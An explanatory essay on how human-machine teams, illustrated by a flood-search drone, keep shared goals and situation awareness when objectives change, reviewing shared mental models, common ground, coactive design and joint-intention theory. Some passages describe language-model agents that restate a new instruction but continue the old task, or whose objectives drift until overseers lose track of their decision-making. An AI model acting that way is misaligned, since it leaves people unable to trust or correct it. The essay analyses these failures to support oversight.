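# Shared goals and shared pictures of the situation in human-machine teams when objectives change

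## What people and machines need to share, and how objectives change

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review that an American expert committee wrote mainly with military operations in mind, defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to complete a task. Team members need compatible ideas of their goals, what is happening around them, and what each of them is able and allowed to decide. These ideas are especially hard to keep compatible during an objective change, which is any addition, revision, withdrawal or reordering of the team's goals while work is under way.

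The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team" and prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances". He worries that talk of teammates will mislead users about what a machine can do, and he wants a term that presents the machine as serving human goals. The committee considers his objection but keeps "team" because the work is interdependent. It says the word does not imply that people and machines are equal in capability, responsibility or authority.

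### A search in a valley

Suppose a flood has cut off a valley, and six searchers on foot and one drone are looking for missing people. The drone carries a heat-sensing camera and flies itself along parallel lines until it has covered the valley floor. An hour in, two of the searchers hear a woman calling from the far side of the river, which they cannot cross. Their coordinator decides that the team must keep contact with her until a boat arrives, and only the drone can see over the water. The coordinator announces the change by radio, and everyone on foot adjusts. But nobody enters it in the drone's control software, so the drone finishes its line, turns, and flies the next one, away from the woman.

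The drone is working properly, but its software still holds a stale goal, meaning one that continues to guide a member's actions after the team has replaced or withdrawn it.

A goal is a state of affairs the team is trying to bring about. At first this is a fully searched valley floor, and after the find it is unbroken contact with the woman. A plan is a sequence of steps towards the goal, here the parallel flight lines. A constraint is a condition every acceptable plan must meet, such as keeping enough charge to fly home. An operator who tries to correct the drone by sending it a new waypoint above the river changes the plan but not the goal, and once the drone reaches the waypoint its software may well resume the sweep.

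Smaller goals also serve larger ones. The goal "bring everyone out alive" was the same before and after the find, and the switch from sweeping to keeping contact changed only the plan for reaching it. A drone whose software represents no goal above "cover the valley floor" cannot work out from a higher goal that it should switch.

The case is invented, but real searches have the same elements. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, the response combined soldiers, police, search dogs and drones, and people had to process the drones' data by hand after each flight. The National Academies committee uses Surfside to argue that a dog or a drone can fill a role in a search without using the same methods or cues as a person.

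### Lasting knowledge and the current picture

The searchers arrived with some knowledge, such as how the drone's camera performs over wet ground and which of them is a medic. Psychologists call this lasting knowledge a mental model. A team has a shared mental model when its members' mental models of the task, the equipment and each other are compatible. A situation model is one member's current picture of the environment, such as where the woman is and how fast the water is rising.

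Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Team Knowledge*, treat mental models and situation models as different in kind. People acquire mental models through training and experience, then use them on the job to interpret the cues from which they build a situation model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, adds that a person can "run" a mental model to produce predictions, while a state of knowledge lasts only as long as the situation. The review also criticizes some studies for claiming to have found a mental model when they only recorded its momentary state.

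In older systems with fixed roles, people could treat the current goal as part of their stable knowledge of how the work goes. The National Academies committee points out that once tasks and responsibilities move between people and machines during the work, current goals and assignments have to be actively kept up to date as part of the situation model. A searcher who has flown a drone for years may therefore know it well and still be wrong about which goal it is currently pursuing.

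Research on situation awareness deals with keeping the current picture up to date. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the committee adopts, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. The drone's operator might fail at any of them. He might not look at the screen. He might see the drone's marker moving north and think the drone is making a wide circle around the woman, when it is still running its sweep. Or he might know it is still running the sweep but not realize that in four minutes it will pass behind a ridge and lose sight of her.

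### Compatible, not identical

The seven members of the search do not all need the same picture of the situation. Endsley defines *team* situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require, and *shared* situation awareness as the degree to which members have the same picture of the things they all need to know. The medic needs to know the woman's injuries but not the drone's battery level, while the operator needs to know the battery level but not the injuries. Both need to know her position and that keeping contact is now the priority. Members may have few information needs in common, but the current goal is almost always one of them.

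The word "share" blurs this distinction because it has two meanings. As Cooke and colleagues observe, people share a belief by having it in common and share a dessert by dividing it, and teams do both with knowledge. In their example of an operating theatre, the nurse and surgeon need some knowledge in common, but the nurse could not understand everything the surgeon knows and does not need to, as long as what the nurse knows is compatible with it. Complete overlap would be a bad sign, since people form teams for tasks too complex for one person, and a team whose members all think alike is prone to groupthink. A year later, Cannon-Bowers and Salas (2001), in *Reflections on shared cognition*, still listed what must be shared, and what "shared" means, among the field's open questions.

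Specialisation has limits. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reports earlier work by Cooke in which teams learned more about one another's roles over time, and their performance rose as they did. This is an association, and practice could have produced both. Still, it fits the valley example, where an operator who knows roughly what a medic needs will think to keep the camera on the woman's face.

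Agreement is also different from accuracy. Agreement is enough for some matters, such as which side to pass on in a corridor, but when there is a right answer, a team can agree on a wrong one. If the searchers and the drone's software all place the woman on an island she left ten minutes ago, the team will send the boat to the wrong place.

### Knowing that the other knows

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and know they share. Partners can have the same information without having common ground. For example, the operator and the coordinator may each learn independently that the sweep has been cancelled. If neither knows that the other has heard, each may waste time passing on the news or hold back for fear of acting alone.

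The idea comes from the study of conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that uttering a sentence does not yet communicate it. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then has to give evidence of having understood it, well enough for the purpose at hand. Until that happens the speaker cannot tell which of four states the listener is in:

- the listener did not notice that anyone spoke;
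- the listener noticed, but did not hear the words correctly;
- the listener heard the words, but did not understand what the speaker meant;
- the listener understood.

The scheme also applies to machines. When the operator sends a command and the drone's radio returns an automatic receipt, the receipt is evidence that the command arrived, but not of which goal the software is now using. Clark and Brennan found that people look for stronger evidence of understanding, and that one of the most common forms is an appropriate next action. For the drone, that would be turning round and circling the woman.

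Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended this account from conversation to teamwork, with a view to designing automation. They define common ground as a process of communicating, testing, updating and repairing mutual understanding, rather than a state of having the same knowledge, data and goals. Partners also enter a mostly unspoken agreement, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, to relax some of their own short-term goals for the sake of the joint work, repair common ground when it weakens, and tell the others before dropping out. The National Academies committee notes that other writers use "common ground" and "shared situation awareness" for the same thing, and leans towards the latter because it has better measures. The choice of term reflects rival accounts of how teams maintain understanding, which the next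 section compares.

### What "understanding" means in a machine

A machine's "understanding" here means the representations it keeps (for a drone, a stored goal, a map, an estimate of where the woman is) and the actions they produce. This use of the word doesn't assume that the machine has conscious experience. The National Academies committee similarly uses AI "self-awareness" to mean only a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities. Research on human teams has long taken a similar approach. Cooke and colleagues assume little about the form knowledge takes in the head and treat people's actions as an approximate guide to that knowledge.

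Both halves of the definition are necessary. The drone's status display might show "maintain contact" while the flight controller, a separate program, keeps working through its list of lines. Someone who checked only the stored label would wrongly conclude that the drone had the new goal. A drone circling over the river might also appear to have the new goal when it is only waiting for a gust to pass before it resumes the sweep. Similarly, a language-model agent, which uses a large language model to take actions with tools over many steps, can restate a user's new instruction correctly and then carry on with the old task.

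### How objectives change

Objective changes differ in form, and each form asks something different of a partner who has to catch up.

| Form | In the valley | What the partner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Keep contact with the woman as well as sweeping | Fit the new goal in beside the old one, and report if both cannot be met |
| Revised | Sweep only the east bank | Replace the old version, and redo any plan that rested on it |
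| Withdrawn | Stop the sweep, because nobody else is missing | Stop, and clear out whatever still serves the old goal |
| Reordered | Sweep and keep contact, but contact comes first | Keep both goals, and change which one gives way in a conflict |

Ordinary speech often leaves unclear how an objective has changed. "Stay with her" could mean that the sweep is over, or that it should wait until the boat arrives. The searchers on foot will probably work out which is meant from their lasting knowledge of rescues, in which one find rarely ends a search. The drone's software needs to be told explicitly, because the two readings produce the same behaviour now but different behaviour in half an hour. Withdrawing a goal poses a difficulty that adding one does not, because the partner must find and cancel steps already in progress, such as a queue of waypoints or a second drone on its way to relieve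 the first.

It matters as well who learns of the change first.

If a human learns of the change first, as in the valley, the people need to tell the machine, and the machine needs to adopt the change and show that it has done so. A machine may also learn of the change through goal inference, which means working out a partner's goal from what the partner does or says. For example, six searchers converging on one stretch of river bank are a strong hint that the goal has changed, although they may instead be looking for a place to cross.

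Suppose instead that the drone's camera had picked up the woman before anyone heard her. The drone then has evidence for changing the objective but may not have permission to change it. It has to report the find, and the people have to decide before it flies out of range. Much depends here on transparency, meaning how far a machine shows its goals, reasoning, expectations and uncertainty to its partners. A drone that broke off the sweep without warning would also do damage, because the searchers would go on believing that it had covered ground it never flew over. Klein and colleagues want the duty to give notice for this case.

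Sometimes a change of objective comes from an outside authority, as when a regional flood centre orders everyone out because a dam upstream is about to release water. Until the order arrives, the searchers and the drone share the same outdated goal, so checking with each other would not expose the error. When it arrives, it may reach only one of them. Klein and colleagues discuss a similar problem between two drivers, Alice and Bob, who arrange through a go-between to travel home in convoy. Bob is to follow Alice, but is unsure whether she ever agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and leave, and she then circles back to look for him. Klein and colleagues' remedy is for the two drivers to confirm the arrangement with each other directly. In the flood search, whoever receives the order has to pass it on and check that it has taken effect, both among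 the people and in the drone's software.

### Three meanings of "decision boundary"

Writers on human-machine teams use "decision boundary" for three different things.

The **competence boundary** separates the cases that a person or machine handles reliably from those it does not. The drone's camera may find people reliably on open grass but not under wet trees. The glossary of the National Academies report uses the term "brittleness" for automation that fails, often unexpectedly, at the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

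The **authority boundary** separates the decisions a person or machine may make alone from those they must refer to someone else. People set this boundary and can move it without changing the machine's abilities. Each kind of action has its own boundary. The National Academies committee asks whom an autonomous system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A drone might be allowed to return home on a low battery without asking anyone, but not to abandon a sweep.

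The **switching threshold** is the point at which a system's choice flips from one option to another. It is similar to a decision boundary in machine learning, which separates the inputs that a classifier puts in one category from those it puts in another. Suppose the drone's software gives a value *K* to staying with the woman and a value *F* to finding another person, and estimates the chance of finding someone as *p*. The drone leaves her when *pF* > *K*, or *p* > *K*/*F*. Under the original objective *K* was zero, so any chance of a find sent the drone onwards. If the operator now sets *K* to half of *F*, the drone will stay until *p* passes one half. The new objective changes the threshold but not the drone's competence or authority. The new threshold is hard to see from the ground, because the drone hovers in exactly the same way at *p* = 0.1 and at *p* = 0.49.

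A searcher who sees the drone leave the woman cannot tell why just by watching, and each cause needs a different fix. If the camera lost her in fog, the task exceeded the drone's competence, and wider permissions will not help. If the software had her in view but lacked permission to suspend the sweep, someone with authority has to grant it. If the drone had permission but the weights still put the next line of the sweep first, the operator has to change the weights. People can look up a machine's permissions if someone wrote them down, but they mostly have to learn its competence from experience with it. Later experiments test how well they do this.

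## Theories of shared understanding in teams

Research on human-machine teams draws on five main accounts of how a team keeps a shared understanding, most of which were first developed for human teams. They differ mainly on whether a team builds this understanding through training before the task or through communication during it. A change in objective challenges both views because it makes some of the team's training out of date and leaves little time to talk.

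### Shared mental models

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse put forward the theory of shared mental models in 1993 as a way to study team training. They proposed that members who have similar models of the task and of each other can predict what their teammates will need and do, and so can act before anyone asks. As *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* recounts, they gave each member as many as four models:

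- a task model, covering procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them;
- an equipment model, covering the technical systems and how they work;
- a team model, covering teammates' habits, beliefs and personalities;
- a team interaction model, covering roles and who communicates with whom, how and how often.

The theory explains why a single radio message was enough for the searchers on foot in the flooded valley. They already knew what a rescue involves once someone has found a survivor, so the coordinator only had to tell them which kind of situation they were now in. A team should be able to adapt to a new objective with little communication if its training covered changes of that kind.

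Mental models may not keep up with changes that the training did not cover, because they are held in long-term memory and evolve slowly. Researchers disagree about whether they shift gradually or in spurts, when a person encounters a new model that can replace the old one, but the 2022 review reports that inaccurate models are hard to correct. A team whose models are closely matched but outdated is therefore likely to keep coordinating smoothly toward an outdated goal. Its members will still predict each other correctly, so they will not learn from their interactions that the goal has changed.

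The drone's operator learned his equipment model by flying the drone, but a software update can suddenly make that model wrong without changing anything he can see.

### Team situation awareness

Endsley's account focuses on members' current picture of the situation, which lasting knowledge helps produce. Shared mental models direct members' attention and help them interpret what they notice. Members keep their pictures compatible by communicating, monitoring one another and cross-checking to find and resolve discrepancies. Salas and colleagues added in 1995 that how much of the picture members must share depends on how interdependent their tasks are.

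On this account, a change of objective changes what each person needs to know. During the sweep, only the operator needed to know the drone's battery level. Once the team relies on the drone to keep contact with the woman, the coordinator needs to know it too, because a flat battery would now break that contact, whereas before it would only have delayed a flight line. If the coordinator's display was designed for the sweep, it probably doesn't show the battery level, so the coordinator could know the new goal and still lack the information it requires.

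Researchers can detect the problem with Endsley's measurement technique, in which they pause a simulation at intervals and ask people about the state of the world. They can add a question about what the team is now trying to achieve. The technique works only where someone can stop the action, which rules out most real operations.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, identify two assumptions behind this theory. The first is that repeated exchange corrects errors and so brings members' pictures of the situation closer together. The second is that what members keep track of, including the objectives that govern a teammate's behaviour, stays bounded enough for those pictures to converge. They think that some AI systems break both assumptions, an argument discussed below.

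### Joint activity and common ground

Clark and Brennan start their study of conversation from the premise that people never understand each other perfectly. Partners aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes", so how well they need to understand each other depends on the purpose. A listener may just nod at gossip, but people writing down a telephone number tend to repeat it. In British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the number more than 70% of the time.

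Partners should therefore want stronger evidence of understanding just after an objective changes than before, since a misunderstanding would now do more harm. But people also try to keep their combined effort low, and partners may set different standards for that evidence. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son a game and testing him long after the boy thinks he has understood. In the valley, the operator may consider the matter closed when he says "got it", while the coordinator is waiting to see the drone turn round.

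Shared understanding also depends on the medium. A radio call reaches everyone who is listening but leaves no record, so a searcher who switches on ten minutes later misses it. A typed order stays on the screen, but its sender cannot tell whether anyone has read it.

Klein and colleagues apply these ideas to work in general. They call an activity joint when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. The parties must be able to predict and redirect one another, and to maintain common ground. They must also keep renewing the Basic Compact, the agreement to continue coordinating and to give notice before dropping out.

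Klein and colleagues expect common ground to fail in some places even while partners build it in others, because the partners see different data and interpret it differently. In one breakdown that recurred in the incidents they studied, party A wrongly believes that party B knows something. B does not know that he is supposed to know it, so he never asks. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation and interprets whatever B does next based on that mistake. Their understandings of the situation drift further apart until something happens that makes no sense to one of them.

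A flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami shows how this can undo a change of plan. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead, agreed a new route with the captain and got air traffic control to approve it. He then considered the matter settled and turned to the roughly 30 other aircraft he was responsible for. The next control centre along the route rejected the change and put the aircraft back on its original plan. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controllers knew about the storms. They did not have full weather information for that area, and they were concentrating on other traffic. The aircraft circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel and the crew flew through the weather to land.

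Everyone in this case communicated, and the team had already made the right change once, but the reason for it did not reach the second centre. Klein and colleagues use a smaller mishap to argue for explaining reasons. An assistant sent a colleague the slides for a talk without the exercise handouts, because she took "presentation" to mean only the slide file. They doubt that a rule of reporting back would have helped, since she would probably have reported back only if she was unsure, and then she would simply have asked. They think a better safeguard would have been to tell her the purpose, which was for the colleague to run the same session again. For the drone's operator, "keep her in view until the boat arrives" is a better instruction than a set of coordinates, because he then also knows what to do if she moves.

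Their account also defines "redirection overhead" as the time and energy that members waste when they keep working the old way after someone has called a change and before everyone has heard it. The drone's extra flight lines in the valley are an example.

A shorter companion article by Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, uses the theory to set requirements for machines. An artificial partner should be able to convey its current and possible goals, so that people can negotiate over them when the situation changes, and it should signal when it cannot do its part. The second requirement is hard to meet. For example, aircraft automation can compensate for ice on a wing so well that the crew notices nothing until the automation reaches its limit and returns control of an aircraft in trouble. Designers usually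 add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

A shared display also does not guarantee shared understanding. The article describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on the large shared screen. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his officers had noticed it, so he telephoned the officer to ask.

Klein and colleagues judged in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. They compared future machine partners to a young child or a novice, who takes language literally and misses much of what is going on. That comparison needs revisiting now that language-model agents can discuss a goal in ordinary sentences. However, the compact requires an agent to give notice when it stops pursuing a goal, and the ability to discuss the goal does not establish whether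 the agent will do so.

### Interactive team cognition

In 2000, Nancy Cooke worked out how to measure what team members know. She later argued that the field was wrong to explain team cognition by how similar members' static knowledge is. *Interactive team cognition* (Cooke, Gorman and colleagues, 2013) sets out this objection and makes three claims: team cognition is an activity, not a property or a product; researchers should measure it at the level of the whole team; and it is inseparable from its context. *Team Cognition as Interaction* restates the theory and locates team cognition in the team's interactions.

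After an objective change, a researcher testing shared mental models would ask each member for the current goal and compare the answers. A researcher following Cooke would instead examine who told whom, how quickly, who answered, and whether the team reorganised its communication around the new task. In the valley, the team might well get full marks on a questionnaire, since all the people know that contact with the woman now comes first, but a record of the interactions would show that nobody passed this on to the drone.

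A variation on the valley example also poses a problem for the theory. Suppose the operator does send the new goal and promptly tells the coordinator that the display shows it, but the flight controller still has the old sweep lines. The communication looks exemplary, but the goal is still out of date, and someone has to inspect what the machine has stored to find that out. A defender of the theory could correctly answer that the drone's flight is part of the interaction and would reveal the error, but it would do so only after the drone had left.

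The theory has also been difficult to put into practice. Cooke had already urged researchers to question team members together and have them agree on their answers, so that the personalities and leadership that shape the team's work would also shape its answers. She noted in 2004 that very few studies did this, and the 2022 review found that little had changed.

### Coactive design

The fifth account concerns engineering more than psychology. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe an approach they call coactive design, which begins with interdependence, meaning how each party's work relies on the other's. Designers have often begun instead by dividing tasks between the person and the machine, or by deciding how much the machine may do alone.

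Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already asked for two properties. People need to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and they need to be able to redirect it smoothly when they see a reason to intervene. Johnson and colleagues settled in 2014 on three requirements:

- **Observability.** Partners make their status, intentions and knowledge visible to each other.
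- **Predictability.** Partners act regularly enough that others can rely on them when planning their own actions.
- **Directability.** Partners can direct each other's behaviour and accept direction.

Direction runs both ways, which matters if the machine learns of a change first and needs a person to make a decision.

A machine can meet one requirement and fail the others, as Klein and colleagues show with a simulator study by Sarter and Woods. A pilot has programmed an approach to one runway, with altitude limits at several points on the way down. Ground equipment fails, and the controllers switch the landing to the parallel runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, the automation accepts it but also deletes the altitude limits, which still apply. The only sign of the deletion is that two indications disappear from the cockpit display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed, and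 12 of the 14 who did could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

The automation in this study was directable, since it took the new runway at once. But its behaviour was hard to predict, because it did not treat the runway as the only change, as a human co-pilot would have. It was also barely observable, because an indication that vanishes is easier to miss than one that appears. The figures show that a machine can accept a revised objective and lose the parts of the old one that the revision did not change. They do not show which of the two defects did more harm, or how many pilots a clearer display would have helped.

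The three requirements can also conflict. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that a more adaptable machine may be less predictable, and that operators may hesitate to adjust their habits to a machine that keeps adjusting to theirs. If a drone worked out the new goal from the searchers' movements, the operator would not have to give it a command, but he could no longer be sure that it would finish a line it had started.

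Their partial remedy is to use what they call policies, which are limits on the machine's behaviour that people can change while it is running. In the longer paper, Klein and colleagues specify that something outside the machine's own software should enforce these limits, so that a faulty program cannot bypass them. A policy sets the boundary of the machine's authority. For example, it might allow the drone to adjust its altitude and distance, but not to abandon a person it has found.

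### Preparation or communication

The case for preparation is strongest when teammates have no time to talk. Relay runners, for example, pass the baton at close to full speed within a short stretch of track. They have rehearsed the exchange so often that a one-word signal is enough, and a coach who tried to tell them when to pass would only confuse them.

The case for communication is strongest when nobody foresaw the change. Klein and colleagues argue that no amount of procedure or documentation can entirely prevent a loss of common ground, and that every plan will need adjustment or even drastic revision. But communication takes time and attention, and more of both as a team grows, so a coordinator with thirty drones cannot discuss each change with all of them.

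In practice the theories overlap. The team interaction model of 1993 is knowledge about how to communicate, and Klein and colleagues count what partners know before they start as one component of common ground. A team can therefore prepare for changes it cannot foresee by rehearsing how it will announce and confirm them. Even without knowing that a woman would call from across the river, the searchers could have agreed that whoever announced a new priority would also name the person to enter it in the drone's software.

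Evidence that would decide between the theories is hard to find, because good mental models and good communication tend to occur together. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, each improves the other, and when both are poor, each makes the other worse. If a well-prepared team adapts quickly, the cause might be what its members knew or how they communicated. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed, and then change the objective.

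Machines somewhat change the balance between preparation and communication. Preparing a machine means programming or training it, and a rule such as "stop sweeping when you find someone" is limited by what its author foresaw. Communicating with a machine requires it to store its goal in a form it can report and change. Klein and colleagues complained that traditional planning software instead took in a set of goals and produced a plan it treated as complete. Logical and probabilistic models of shared goals are meant to give machines goals they can report and change.

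### Can repeated updating widen the gap?

All five accounts allow for error, but those that rely on communication mostly expect more communication to bring partners' understanding closer together. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (2025), Lou and colleagues wrote that continuous feedback loops keep a team's shared awareness adaptive. A year later, Lou and colleagues argued that with some AI systems the same loops can make the partners' understanding diverge.

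The argument is about agentic AI, systems that plan and act over many steps. An older system's objective stayed the same unless somebody deliberately changed it, so a person could understand it better with each exchange. An agent's objective may change when its developer updates the model or rewrites its standing instructions, when someone gives it new tools, or when its memory of past sessions alters what it treats as important. The person may not know about these changes.

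Lou and colleagues then describe several ways in which updating could fail. An agent may revise its plan faster than a person can follow, and because early steps limit later ones, a small early misreading can affect everything later. Its fluent intermediate results may anchor the person's thinking, so that each step looks reasonable while the overall result drifts from what the person wanted. The agent learns from replies that its own earlier outputs shaped, so it and the person may confirm each other's errors. A correction that was right when the person made it can also lapse when the agent's priorities shift again, which Lou and colleagues call "corrective obsolescence".

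A small calculation helps to test this. Suppose the drone's software gives some weight, on a scale of 0 to 100, to staying with the woman, and the operator has a belief about what that weight is. The weight rises by 4 points between exchanges, and each exchange closes half the gap between his belief and the truth. Just before each exchange, the gap is 4, then 6, then 7, then 7.5, and it levels off at 8. In general, if the weight moves by *d* each round and an exchange closes a fraction *c* of the gap *g*, then

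*g*(next) = (1 − *c*) × *g* + *d*

and the gap settles at *d*/*c*. Without any exchanges it would simply grow by 4 each round and reach 40 after ten.

A shifting objective alone, then, does not make updating harmful. The operator never quite catches up, which can fairly be called corrective obsolescence, but he is far better off than if he had stopped asking. Updating widens the gap only if something else also happens. The operator might misread what he learns and correct his belief in the wrong direction, which makes *c* negative, so that the gap grows with every exchange. Or the exchanges might themselves move the weight because the software learns from his replies. If nothing else moved the weight, there would have been no gap without the exchanges.

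The argument therefore rests on anchoring and mutual confirmation, and the evidence for these is thin. The 2026 paper is a commentary and reports no new data. The research it cites on anchoring shows that algorithmic advice can anchor people's reasoning even when they have a chance to correct it. This makes a wrong correction plausible, but it is far from showing that a person and an agent move further apart the more they communicate.

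An older source that the commentary does not discuss provides some support. Klein and colleagues describe a breakdown in which party A explains away one anomaly after another and ends up further from the truth than when he began. This is wrong-way correction, and it happened between people whose objectives were stable. It suggests that the danger Lou and colleagues describe is real but doesn't depend on agentic AI. A machine whose objectives shift would just give people more anomalies to explain away.

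An experiment could settle much of this by varying how often a person and an agent exchange updates while the agent's objective changes on a fixed schedule. It could use a measure Lou and colleagues propose, "projection congruence", the degree to which the two expect the same future steps and give similar weight to competing objectives. If congruence rose with the number of exchanges, the strong form of their claim would be false for that task.

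Their practical advice holds either way. They want an agent to get fresh permission from a person before it extends a plan beyond its original scope, commits resources irreversibly or hands part of the task to another system. The person can give this permission without having followed every change. These checkpoints also guard against what Lou and colleagues call "oversight decoupling", in which a person and an agent agree about the state of the task but the person has lost track of how the agent is making its decisions.

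An even simpler remedy for model updates and new standing instructions is for whoever makes the change to announce it, since these changes happen at a definite moment. Changes that build up through an agent's memory have no such moment, so checkpoints would be worth the effort for those.

### Tool or teammate

Several researchers, including Ben Shneiderman, have objected to calling machines teammates. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass doubted that robots could meet people's expectations of a teammate. Klein and colleagues report a different objection from William Clancey, who thought the joint activity of people and software agents was too shallow to count as collaboration because the software's goals were artificial constructs. In his view, a true collaborator needs the kind of consciousness that lets it have a project of its own, beyond a job or a task. He preferred to call such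 software an "assistant".

Klein and colleagues agree that people deal with machines very differently than they deal with each other, and they expect that people will have to make up for what the machine lacks. They still use the vocabulary of teamwork because it may lead designers to build automation that surprises its users less often.

A better defence is interdependence, which was the National Academies committee's reason for keeping the word "team" and is the central idea of coactive design. The searchers in the valley rely on the drone to watch the woman, and the drone relies on them for its goal. If the goal changes and the drone does not receive the new one, the team loses her, whatever people call the drone. This defence does not require the drone to have a project of its own. It also does not show that "teammate" is a good word, only that avoiding the word does not solve the coordination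 problem.

Calling automation a "teammate" may still affect how people behave. The pilots in the simulator study could reasonably have expected a human colleague to keep track of the altitude limits, but the automation did not. If the word encourages such expectations, Shneiderman's worry about misleading users applies most when an objective changes, because people then rely on a partner to work out which old instructions still hold. The study did not vary what the pilots called the automation, so it cannot show whether the word matters.

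The two sides also tend to place responsibility differently. Someone who thinks of the drone as a tool will expect its designer and operator to make sure it has the current goal. Someone who thinks of it as a teammate may expect it to report that it is still following an old one. A designer can build in that report without believing that the drone has a duty to make it, but the operator has to know whether the drone will do so. If he expects a warning and the drone doesn't give one, he will take its silence to mean that it has the current goal.

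## Formal models of changing a shared goal

An operator who assumes that a silent drone has the current goal is relying on a rule about when partners must communicate. Formal models state such rules precisely enough to program into a machine. The theory of joint intentions defines when a team member may give up a shared goal and what it must do first. Other models cover unannounced changes, where a machine has to infer a person's new goal or a person has to make sense of a machine's new plan.

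### Joint persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, compare a convoy with ordinary traffic. Drivers in both coordinate, but only those in the convoy are doing something together, while those in traffic just follow signs and rules. Cohen and Levesque attribute the difference to certain beliefs and goals that convoy members share. Maintaining these takes effort, which members accept because it protects the joint work against some failures and misunderstandings.

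*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) builds the definition from the case of one person. Someone has a persistent goal *p* if she believes *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until she believes it is true or never will be. A further condition, *q*, is her reason for having the goal, and she may also drop the goal if she comes to believe *q* no longer holds. For a searcher in the flooded valley, *p* is "the valley floor has been fully searched" and *q* might be "nothing else is more urgent".

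Replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" would extend this definition only to teams whose members never learn anything privately. Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on, and the definition would require a mutual goal to last until the whole team mutually believed it was over. If the drone's operator alone discovers that the sweep has become impossible, he can no longer have it as a goal. The mutual goal therefore ends before the rest of the team has heard, which the definition does not allow. Letting the commitment lapse whenever mutual belief breaks down would not solve the problem, because any doubt about a teammate would then end the team's commitment.

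Levesque and colleagues solve this with a weaker attitude. A member has *p* as a *weak goal* if he either wants *p* in the ordinary way, or has privately concluded that *p* is finished and wants to make that mutually believed. A team then has a *joint persistent goal* if three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants *p* to become true.
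3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them still has *p* at least as a weak goal.

The duty to give notice follows from the third condition. A member who privately learns that the goal is finished stops pursuing it, but acquires a new persistent goal of making this known to everyone. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why contracts usually name something concrete to deliver. Each party must do what it promised and also be able to show the other that it has.

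A change of objective rarely means that the old goal has been achieved or become impossible. The searchers could still have covered the valley floor, but something else had become more important. The 1990 definition lets a team drop a goal once its members mutually believe that *q* has lapsed, but its version of the weak goal does not cover a member who discovers the lapse alone. *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe's 1997 account of software built on the theory, gives a version that does. Under it, a member who privately finds the goal achieved, impossible or irrelevant has the same duty in each case.

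In the valley, the coordinator learns that the sweep is no longer the top priority. Her radio message fulfills her duty to the people on foot. If the drone counts as a member of the team, she still has a duty to it until its software has the change and the people know that it does. But the theory requires the drone to fly its extra lines, because a member must keep working on the goal until there is mutual belief about its status, even if he suspects that a partner is on the way to call it off. Levesque and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that joint projects would collapse if members quit on suspicion, and that a member who is wasting his time can at least count on the others to tell him.

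After dropping the old goal, a team still has to set up the new one. Tambe describes a protocol for this in which one member requests a commitment and every other member confirms or refuses. The requester has to resend the message if it did not get through, and a single refusal prevents a joint commitment. If the coordinator had waited for confirmation from the drone's software as well as from the people, the missing confirmation would have exposed the problem before the drone turned away.

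### What the definition demands

Mutual belief is a high standard. Levesque and colleagues assume that members can always communicate and can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is doubtful over a radio. The coordinator cannot be sure that her message arrived until she hears a reply, the operator cannot be sure that his reply arrived, and each further acknowledgement leaves its sender with the same doubt. The definition is also fragile, because if the operator merely believes that the coordinator suspects him of having given up, the two have no joint commitment, even if both are working hard.

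Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show by example that people can act jointly without ever reaching common belief (another name for mutual belief). They propose a weaker condition, action-stamped common belief, which they argue is in a sense both necessary and sufficient. It ties each member's beliefs to the moment when that member acts, rather than to one moment for the whole team. This suits a search better, because the medic can learn of the new goal ten minutes after the operator, as long as each knows it by the time they act.

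Tambe turned to the theory because simpler methods had failed. He was building simulated helicopter pilots for military training and had written specific coordination plans for the situations he expected. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving his company at the battle position. Another time, the company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed into a hillside. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the others planned a long detour around it. Tambe added a special plan after each failure, but new failures kept appearing. He replaced the plans with about 300 general rules, most importantly the duty to make the end of a team activity mutually known.

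The theory ignores the burden and risk of sending a message, but his software weighed them against the harm of leaving teammates uninformed. Its messages also included the information teammates needed for the next step. Under the theory, scouts need only report that they have finished, but the company also needs to know where the enemy is. Likewise, "the sweep is off" would have released everyone in the valley from the old goal without telling the drone's operator where to find the woman.

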